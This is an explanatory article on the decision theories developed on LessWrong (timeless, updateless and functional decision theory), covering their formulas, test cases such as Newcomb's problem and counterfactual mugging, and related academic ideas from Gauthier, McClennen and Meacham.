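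Persuasion probably explains much of the gap, given how one-sided the material on LessWrong was and how many readers first encountered the problem there. But the surveys had no question about what people thought before they found the site, so nobody can say how much of it persuasion explains.

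## How do the theories invented on the forums work?

The decision theories from LessWrong treat a decision as the result of a calculation that can happen in more than one place. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) uses this idea to recommend both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion, the two answers that forum writers wanted from a single theory. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) adds that an agent should keep to whatever plan looked best before it had learned anything. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) drew on both to present a theory of that name (FDT) to academic philosophers.

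### Two calculators

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, each working out 123 × 456. You know exactly how each machine works and its starting state, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you then learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude that the one on Venus does too, without waiting for light to travel between them.

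Standard causal graphs can't represent this inference. A causal graph has a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In Judea Pearl's theory of such graphs, two quantities that don't affect each other are correlated only if they share a cause that you haven't fully observed. For example, if someone on Earth writes the same number on two cards and mails one to Mars and the other to Venus, reading one card tells you what is on the other, because you didn't know which number the sender had written. But you already know all the physical causes of the calculators' displays, so the theory implies that the displays are independent, when in fact they are correlated.

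Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node, for the answer to 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. You know which calculation the machines are doing but not its result, and you can reason about that unknown result as you would about any other unknown cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, you would guess that the answer was 56,088 and that the third machine had made an error, just as you would with three imperfect measurements of anything else.

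### Cutting the graph

TDT puts a node of this kind behind the agent's decision, then uses a method of Pearl's often called graph surgery. To find out what would happen if someone changed one quantity, you set its node to the new value, cut the arrows leading into it, and recalculate everything downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

For example, low air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings. A low reading is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but not if you pushed the needle down with your finger, because that cuts the arrow from the air pressure to the needle. Pearl writes the probability of a storm after you push the needle as P(storm | do(needle = low)), to distinguish it from the conditional probability P(storm | needle = low).

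CDT, in Pearl's version, operates on the physical act. In Newcomb's problem this cuts the link between your act and whatever the predictor noticed about you, so the million is equally likely to be there whatever you do. TDT operates one step further back, on the result of the calculation that produces the act. In slightly tidied notation, Yudkowsky's rule is to choose the act A that maximizes

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

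The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The arrow is the counterfactual conditional from Gibbard and Harper's formula for CDT, and surgery on the graph gives its probability. Yudkowsky replaces their supposition that I do A with the supposition that this computation has A as its result.

The rule refers to the computation that is applying it, but Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this apparent circularity is harmless. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can be written to contain accurate descriptions of themselves, and the agent needs only a label for its own output, which it can use without knowing in advance what the output is.

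In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the result of your calculation to your act. Another runs to the prediction, because the predictor made it by modelling how you decide. Setting the result to "take one box" therefore changes both the act and the prediction. The expected values are then the same as under EDT, so TDT recommends one-boxing. This doesn't require your choice to send a signal into the past, just as the calculator on Mars doesn't need to send one to Venus.

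For the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, substituted chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and people find it hard to reason as if it didn't. A gene makes its carriers likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. Gum itself gives some protection:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
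| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum-chewers die far more often than other people because most of them have the gene. Chewing is therefore evidence that you have it, and EDT appears to advise against chewing. But the result of your deliberation doesn't affect your genes, so TDT uses the same probability p of having the gene for both options. Your risk of death is 0.89p + 0.08(1 − p) if you chew and 0.99p + 0.11(1 − p) if you don't, and the first is lower for every value of p. TDT therefore agrees with CDT that you should chew.

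Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from the case of the inherited disease. According to TDT, the difference is that the predictor has modelled your decision and the gene hasn't. Yudkowsky also argued that even a causal decision theorist must see some difference. A causal theorist would accept a chance to commit to one-boxing before the predictor looks, but would refuse to commit to giving up gum, because that commitment would have no effect on the gene. This is good evidence that the two problems differ in structure, but it doesn't establish that the difference still matters once the predictor has gone, which causal theorists dispute.

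### Where TDT was incomplete

Yudkowsky thought TDT would solve 95% of the Newcomblike problems he had seen in the literature, if you drew the graph correctly. He limited his claim to problems in which your payoff depends on the type of decision you make, not on the algorithm you use to make it.

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* soon found a game outside that limit. Omega invites you to submit an AI to play a prisoner's dilemma against AIs that run TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The TDT players know what you have submitted, but each is equally likely to face your AI or another TDT player.

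Suppose you submit an AI that runs CDT and will certainly defect. A TDT player reasons that cooperating earns 5 against its own kind and 0 against your AI, an average of 2.5. If it defects, the other TDT players defect as well, and it gets 1. So it cooperates, and your AI gets 6. An AI running TDT would have gotten only 5, so someone who follows TDT has a reason to build an AI that doesn't follow it.

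Yudkowsky replied that the other players in this game respond to how your entry reasons, so the game falls outside the class of games his claim covered. He also wondered whether TDT players could deter people from submitting such an AI by refusing to cooperate with anyone who did. But each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and he called the question of who acts first in such a standoff an open problem.

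He acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to draw the graph when one computation depends on another, resembles it imperfectly, or reasons about it without simulating it. He still thought the approach improved on CDT, whose defenders, in his view, took their counterfactuals as given.

### Counterfactual mugging

The problem that did most to separate UDT from TDT appeared on LessWrong before either theory had a written outline. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted in March 2009, describes a meeting with Omega, the superintelligent predictor from Yudkowsky's post. Omega has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and it asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega is completely honest and predicts you accurately.

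Before the toss, being someone who pays is plainly a good gamble, worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

But you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, when paying gets you nothing. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't gain from a reputation for paying. Vladimir Nesov added that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so that readers couldn't pay for the sake of another version of themselves.

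One commenter defended paying by asking readers to imagine that the coin had come up heads. Omega appears and tells you this, and says you would have received $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. The commenter argued that you would then wish you were someone who pays. Another commenter didn't see how this helped a person whose coin had landed tails.

A third invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's payoffs, being someone who pays is then the better plan only if the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 33%. Nesov's problem remains, since he stipulates that you have met Omega. But the example shows that an agent that judges plans by their average results must decide which possible situations to include in the average and how much weight to give each one.

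EDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay after the coin has landed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that they differ about earlier promises. A follower of CDT will commit to paying only if Omega hasn't scanned them yet, because a later commitment can't cause Omega to predict payment. A follower of EDT will still commit after the scan, as long as they don't know how the coin landed.

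TDT's answer is less clear. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes it as apparently undefined. But Yudkowsky's formula takes the rest of the universe as given, and if that includes a coin showing tails, the agent can't win the $10,000 and TDT recommends refusing to pay. MIRI's researchers came to interpret TDT this way. In Rob Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between people at MIRI and at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Bensinger says later theories replaced TDT because it refuses to pay.

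### Dai's program

Dai's first version of UDT, now known as UDT1, has no step in which the agent revises its probabilities after an observation. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he described the agent as a program S that has preferences about how certain other programs run. These might be candidate descriptions of the physical universe, each of which contains S as a part. When S receives an input X, it considers each possible output Y and asks how all those programs would run if S returned Y on X. It then returns the output that maximizes

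Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

Here E₁ is a complete history of what happens when the first program runs, E₂ is a history of the second, and so on. P_Y is the probability of those histories given that S returns Y, and U is their utility.

S's output can affect a program that doesn't contain S. The program may contain different code that always gives the same answer as S, or always gives the first digit of S's answer. Dai called these effects the logical consequences of S's output.

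He wrote the counterfactual mugging as a short program that starts with $100 in the AI's account. He swapped the sides of the coin, so in his version Omega asks for money on heads:

- If the coin lands heads, run S on the input "heads". If S pays, take $100 from the account.
- If the coin lands tails, predict what S would have done on "heads". If the prediction is that S pays, add $10,000.

With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

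| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S pays on "heads" | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| S refuses on "heads" | $100 | $100 | $100 |

With a perfect Omega, paying averages $4,950 more than refusing, as in Nesov's calculation. If Omega is imperfect but equally accurate whether S pays or refuses, paying still has the higher average whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%.

After seeing heads, an agent that updated in the ordinary way would give tails a probability of zero and drop the third column of the table. It would then compare $0 with $100 and refuse. S keeps both columns because its output on "heads" affects what happens in both. In Dai's theory, S must consider every possible world where something depends on what it outputs now, even if it has learned that the world isn't the actual one.

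S still learns from evidence. Dai tested the theory on an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, S gives a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes out. S begins with 1/2. If the first ball is red, its best answer for the next is 4/9, as in ordinary probability theory. S's answer after a red ball affects its score only in the runs where the first ball is red. The other runs add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect which option is best. UDT and ordinary updating give different advice only when your response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where you observe something else, and that usually requires someone to predict you.

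### From acts to policies

Dai corrected his theory in February 2010. He had assumed that if S picked the best output for each input separately, those outputs would also make the best overall plan, but he found a case where they might not. *Timeline of decision theory* lists this correction as UDT1.1.

Suppose Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Both copies win money if they choose differently. Copy 1 asks which output would be best on the input "1". That depends on what S returns on "2", which copy 2 can't work out without knowing what S returns on "1". Because the inputs are different, the two outputs don't logically have to match or differ.

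UDT1.1 evaluates complete policies, which here specify what to do on each input. Of the four possible policies, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" win, while the two that give both copies the same answer lose. Both copies make the same comparison and break the tie by the same rule, so they choose the same winning policy and each carries out its own part.

LessWrong gives an example without a tie. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing unless a simulated version of it that saw the other side would make the same choice. An agent running UDT1 may take the $10 if its starting beliefs say that its other self probably will. Taking $20 on both sides is the best of the four policies, so UDT1.1 always recommends it. Written side by side, the two rules are:

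- UDT1: on input x, return the y that maximizes E(U | S(x) = y).
- UDT1.1: find the policy f that maximizes E(U | S = f), then return f(x).

E stands for expected utility calculated from the agent's starting beliefs.

Choosing policies in advance also changes what an agent does about threats. Suppose Alice has warned Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Revenge would now do her more harm than good, so CDT recommends letting the theft go. UDT says she should carry out the threat if people who carry out such threats are robbed rarely enough that the policy leaves them better off on average. Game theorists usually dismiss such threats as not credible, on the grounds that a rational person wouldn't carry them out.

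### Functional decision theory

By 2017 the forum had several theories with similar names, and hardly any of the work was in a form that a philosopher would recognize. In Bensinger's account, Yudkowsky and Soares avoided the name UDT because it seemed unlikely to catch on and already had several meanings. Soares recalled that Dai had declined to co-author their paper, partly over its emphasis on causal graphs. Dai preferred something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on a statement about its own output.

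Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, suggests in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that the theories differ on three separate questions: whether the agent thinks of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm, whether it evaluates options by conditional probability or by something like causal surgery, and whether it updates. This table extends his scheme to the theories described so far:

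| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | How it works out the results | Does it update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Its act | Conditional probability | Yes |
| CDT | Its act | Surgery | Yes |
| TDT | The result of its calculation | Surgery | Yes |
| UDT1 | Its output on the present input | Conditional probability | No |
| UDT1.1 | Its whole policy | Conditional probability | No |
| FDT, as published | Its output on the present input | Surgery | No |

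The last row describes the formula in the 2017 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares preferred a version that chooses policies, but they left it out for simplicity because they thought it made a difference only in some problems with several agents. Bensinger adds that they meant FDT to be neutral between surgery and conditional probability, and that the paper didn't make this clear.

FDT treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Yudkowsky and Soares introduced subjunctive dependence to describe what else changes with the output. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. For example, two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common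 history.

Cause and effect is a special case of this kind of dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes also depends on the sum. Coincidence does not create this dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the three theories in matching form. Here x is what the agent has observed and V is the value of the outcome:

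- EDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
- CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including dependence on mathematical facts. The formulas for EDT and CDT use the observation x to rule out possibilities, while FDT's formula uses it only to specify that the agent is choosing the function's output on input x.

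The consequences are easiest to see in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. If you do see the million, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, as they do in Gibbard and Harper's similar case.

An FDT agent compares two outputs of its function on the input "full box". Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the agent would take both boxes if it found the large one empty. If the output is "one box", the agent sees a full box 99% of the time and takes the million, and it sees an empty one 1% of the time and takes $1,000, for an average of $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", the agent sees an empty box 99% of the time and takes $1,000, and it sees a full one 1% of the time and takes $1,001,000, for an average of $11,000.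 So the agent leaves the thousand even though it can see the million, because it reasons that if it were to take both boxes on seeing a full one, it would probably have seen an empty one instead.

### The cases side by side

The paper's main argument for FDT is that its followers do better across a range of problems. The theories give these recommendations in its main cases:

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
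|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once safe | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Unstable | Stay |
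| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares included the smoking lesion only for its history. They called it "badly confused", because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Their case against EDT relied on XOR blackmail, in which you have heard a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to your house. An honest and accurate predictor writes to say that it has sent this letter if and only if either there are no termites and you will pay it $1,000, or there are termites and you won't pay.

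Once you have the letter, if you pay, the house must be sound, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is p, someone who always refuses loses $1,000,000 × p on average, and someone who always pays loses that plus $1,000 × (1 − p). This is a better objection to EDT than the smoking lesion. Evidential theorists can't answer it by pointing to what the agent already knows about their own desires, because an agent who knows that they will pay still pays.

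The paper tests CDT with a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. You can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. You will die either way, so you may as well save the money. But CDT treats Death's location as independent of your choice. If you expect to stay, you expect Death to be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer, but once you expect to flee, Damascus looks safer.

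James Joyce had proposed that an agent in this position should settle on probabilities at which both options look equally good, here 50.05% for Damascus and 49.95% for Aleppo. Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. The agent values survival at $1 million, and the coin gives them a real 50% chance of it. They turn it down because, by CDT's calculation, they already have about that chance without paying.

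In mechanical blackmail, someone has a program that will publish information ruinous to both of you, costing you $1 million, unless you send $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that you will pay. EDT and CDT recommend paying once the program is running. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer seldom threatens agents who would refuse. This recommendation holds as long as such agents are threatened less than 0.1% of the time, since their average loss is then under $1,000. An FDT agent who is threatened anyway will refuse, knowing that this will lose the $1 million.

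Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes work in a similar way. In the three cases where FDT disagrees with both older theories, its followers accept a loss in the situation they are actually in, because being willing to accept it gives better results on average. The paper's score therefore depends on averaging over situations the agent might have been in.

Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They knew of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they couldn't define fairness exactly. Suppose someone punishes anybody who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would act. That FDT agent always loses this game and others may win it, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour. They thought the right comparison was with a CDT agent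 who has to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent, but they had no general method for translating one game into another.

### Supposing the impossible

If your decision function returns "one box" in some situation, it does so by mathematical necessity. Asking what would follow if it returned "two boxes" therefore means reasoning about a counterpossible, a supposition that something impossible is true. Ordinary logic can't answer the question, because a contradiction implies everything. Both "If my function returned two boxes, I would get $1,000" and "If my function returned two boxes, I would get $1 billion" would be true.

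Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that would take any mathematical statement, suppose it true, and adjust all of the agent's probabilities to match. They didn't know how to define one, so their formula requires the graph G as an input. They described the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Schwarz also notes that the paper doesn't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition.

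They considered letting the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is a possible situation. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function the agent really uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor had modelled the substitute function instead, and so it would again have to suppose that its real function behaves in a way it doesn't.

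They considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about the consequences of conjectures that may turn out to be false. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a mathematician usually stops asking what would follow from a conjecture after seeing it refuted. An FDT agent has to keep asking what would happen if it took two boxes even when it is practically certain that it will take one.

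The missing account matters because FDT's advice depends on the graph. FDT recommends one box if the graph has an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction, and otherwise gives the same advice as CDT. The paper's stories make it fairly clear where the arrows go, but real situations often don't. In one of the stories, ten FDT agents must each spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1 million only if all ten vote. They vote because they know that they reason alike.

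In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how to estimate the number of extra votes that go with one's own in a real presidential election. Abram Demski of MIRI proposed using the correlation between your decision and other people's, as in evidential decision theory (EDT), after setting aside some of what you know about them. He added that so few people vote based on this sort of reasoning that those who do should mostly act as if they each controlled one vote.

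The forum theories also need agents that can be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the value of 123 × 456 or the output of their own code, and can revise their opinions sensibly. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, known as logical uncertainty, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Dai assumed that his program had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities. He called the problem open, and described his use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. MIRI later worked on this problem under the name "logical induction".

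### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Drescher posed a problem to the private mailing list, "agent simulates predictor", which shows that more computing power can leave a UDT agent worse off. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and that the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. The predictor doesn't simulate the agent in detail.

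The agent runs the simulation and learns what the prediction was. The prediction now has probability 1, which stays at 1 whatever the agent conditions on. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the box empty. The agent correctly works out that the box is empty and leaves with $1,000. A simpler agent that couldn't run the simulation might have received the $1 million.

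*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) makes this precise with agents that decide by searching for proofs. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it performs the first act for which it finds a proof. The post uses two standard systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic is for reasoning about whole numbers, and ZFC is a stronger system, a set theory, which proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

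In the case that goes wrong, the agent searches through Peano arithmetic proofs of any length. The predictor uses ZFC but considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Since the predictor's search is finite, the agent can trace it to the end. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it finds a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000 and no proof of anything better, so it takes both. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the box empty.

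Swapping the two methods fixes the problem. The predictor now searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without a limit, and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can't trace the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor makes no mistakes. From this it proves that the box is full if and only if the agent takes one box, and that taking one box therefore yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box and gets the million.

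A commenter on the post pointed out that the agent in the bad case can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so two-boxing might be the right choice for it. But the commenter still worried that the agent proves that one-boxing would yield nothing and never proves that it would yield a million. This is an example of the problem with counterpossibles, because the agent will not take one box, and its axioms allow it to draw the wrong conclusion from supposing that it does.

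An agent could avoid the trap by treating the result of its simulation as UDT treats the coin, and choosing the policy that looked best before it ran the simulation. But if it disregarded every calculation it has done, it would have no idea what its acts lead to. It is unclear which starting beliefs the agent should judge its policies by and how much of its later reasoning it should use, which Demski calls a basic problem with UDT. At times Demski has thought that the updateless approach is "doomed" and that researchers must find another reason to pay the counterfactual mugger.

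## Which forum ideas already had other names in philosophy?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both hold that an agent should choose as if it were determining the result of its calculation everywhere that calculation takes place, and that it should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Academic writers had already developed close versions of both ideas, but usually one without the other.

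### Choosing for your double

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had taken over Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by mail. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others. In each pair, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

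Hofstadter thought the players should all have cooperated. He argued that if they are equally rational and know it, they will all reach the same answer, so either everyone cooperates and gets $57 each or everyone defects and gets $19 each. He called people who reason this way "superrational".

Timeless decision theory (TDT) gives the same advice as Hofstadter's superrationality to someone facing a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged superrationality as an informal forerunner. But Hofstadter assumes that the players think alike, and he gives no method for calculating what to do when they are only somewhat alike. His argument also doesn't distinguish TDT from evidential decision theory (EDT), since an evidential theorist would dismiss the mixed results, where one player cooperates and the other defects, for much the same reason.

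In his 1991 article "Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw", the philosopher John Leslie used the term "quasi-causation" for the link between the actions of exact copies. In his example, you throw a stone and kill a bird, and an exact copy of you is certain to do the same. Your throw ensures both deaths, though your stone hits only one bird. Leslie applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. A reader of Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post based on his referee report on the FDT paper, recommended Leslie's article.

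Leslie's concept is probably the nearest academic equivalent of subjunctive dependence, which in FDT is the relation between two systems that compute the same function. Both terms describe a way of making something happen without causing it. Leslie's example needs a double who acts as you do, but Yudkowsky and Soares connect each system to a mathematical function, so their relation can hold between you and a predictor who has only a description of how you decide.

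### Rational dispositions

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. He contrasted two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for herself at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

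Being constrained pays only if people can tell the two kinds apart reasonably well. Suppose that exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and being exploited 0. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit a constrained one. If half the population is of each kind, the average payoffs are:

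- Constrained: 1/3 + ½ × p × 1/3 − ½ × q × 1/3
- Straightforward: 1/3 + ½ × q × 2/3

The constrained maximizer does better whenever p is more than three times q.

A causal theorist can accept the argument so far, because it recommends acquiring a disposition that has good effects. On Gauthier's stronger view, as Parfit (2001) summarizes it, a disposition is rational if having it will be "expectably-best for us", and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. By this standard, Parfit's stranded driver acts rationally when he pays for his ride, as FDT also implies.

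At least one LessWrong user saw the resemblance between Yudkowsky's approach and Gauthier's. The post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes Yudkowsky's remarks about Rachel and Irene and criticizes what it calls the "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology".

Gauthier and Yudkowsky disagree about why the disposition is beneficial. Gauthier's constrained maximizer benefits causally, because other people notice her disposition and treat her accordingly. But FDT recommends one-boxing even when it is too late to influence Omega.

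In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's theory. He concedes that people's intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his version or causal decision theory (CDT). He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the concept of rationality. This standard differs from Yudkowsky's "Rational agents should WIN" because it concerns how useful a concept is to the people who have it.

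Gary Drescher objected on LessWrong that an agent following Fisher's theory would take both boxes if Omega had filled them before the agent was born. Another reader answered that Fisher had already dealt with this, and that one could move the theory's "critical point" back to the beginning of time. That change would bring the theory close to updateless decision theory (UDT).

Schwarz complained that the FDT paper "closely resembles" Fisher's and Gauthier's proposals and mentions neither. He also asked why an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is at least possible. FDT would then look much more like a theory of dispositions and might not need an account of counterpossibles.

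### Keeping to a plan

Philosophers and economists also study dynamic choice, in which people make several decisions in a row and may want to abandon their own plans. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. In Edward McClennen's 1990 theory, a *resolute* chooser picks the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose something else when deciding afresh.

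Sophisticated and resolute agents choose differently in Nesov's counterfactual mugging. Suppose you hear about the game before Omega has examined you or tossed the coin. If you are a sophisticated follower of EDT or CDT and can't bind yourself, you foresee that you would refuse to pay $100 on tails. You therefore plan to refuse, Omega predicts this, and you get nothing however the coin lands. If you are resolute, you plan to pay because that plan is worth $4,950 on average, and you do pay if the coin lands tails.

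LessWrong's page on UDT calls CDT and EDT "dynamically inconsistent" here, because an agent following either theory would agree beforehand to pay and then refuse. Sylvester Kollin, who has written about academic decision theory in LessWrong comments, replies that this isn't quite right, because a sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and so never planned to pay. Her refusal is therefore consistent, and the objection to it is that she ends up worse off.

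In Nesov's own version, though, the player first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails. A resolute chooser then has no earlier plan to keep, so McClennen's theory doesn't clearly require her to pay. UDT does, because it selects the policy that looks best from her starting beliefs, whether or not she ever considered that policy.

Kollin also finds resolute choice much more permissive than UDT. He says that, as a decision rule, it requires you to rank plans as if you were choosing a whole plan at a single moment, and to keep preferring the same plan as you go along. Neither requirement implies that you must maximize expected utility by your starting beliefs. He adds that McClennen's presentation is unclear in places, because resoluteness sometimes seems to be an ability to make mental commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to how one arrived at the present choice.

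Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. In counterfactual mugging, the case for paying is strongest before the coin toss, but the person needs a reason to pay after seeing tails. The same objection applies to UDT. A designer can avoid it by building a machine that will pay, but that doesn't give a person who has seen tails a new reason to pay.

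### The acts you would have bound yourself to

The academic idea closest to UDT appears in Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Meacham was responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had described several cases in which rational people do badly because they can't bind themselves to a plan.

In one of these, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any single piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first hundred pieces, she would get nearly all of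 the apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought the case shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, and did not count it against standard decision theory. Their view assumes that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this assumption the Binding Principle. He rejects it because it amounts to saying that Eve would be all right in some other situation, and there are rules that would keep her out of trouble in her actual situation.

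As an example he constructs "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do. It evaluates a comprehensive strategy C, a rule that selects an act for every possible decision problem, by the formula

Cohesive EU(C) = Σᵢ P₀(wᵢ : C) × U₀(wᵢ)

The wᵢ are possible worlds, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The colon stands for ordinary conditional probability in the evidential version, and for whatever a causal theorist uses instead in the causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for her present problem.

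The evidential version is almost the same rule as UDT1.1, Dai's corrected theory. Under both, an agent pays in the counterfactual mugging, even if it first hears of the game after the coin lands tails, and leaves the thousand dollars in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. Both still take evidence into account, because a strategy can prescribe different acts depending on what the agent has learned.

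The causal version agrees with UDT less often. Suppose Omega made its prediction before you were born, and let q be the probability that it predicted you would pay. A strategy of paying is worth $5,000 × q − $50, and a strategy of refusing is worth $5,000 × q. Refusing is worth $50 more because your strategy doesn't affect q.

| Rule | Hears of the mugging before Omega's examination and the toss | Hears of it only after tails |
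|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice, with EDT or CDT | Refuses, as planned | Refuses |
| Resolute choice | Pays, as planned | Has no earlier plan to keep |
| Cohesive theory, evidential | Pays | Pays |
| Cohesive theory, causal | Pays | Pays only if binding itself at the start would have influenced Omega |
| UDT | Pays | Pays |

A betting case from Arntzenius shows why a follower of EDT might want the cohesive version of the theory. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she follows EDT and hears "win", she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears "lose", she would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games.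 A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7. A follower of cohesive EDT does what she would have bound herself to do before hearing any predictions, so she also bets on the Yankees.

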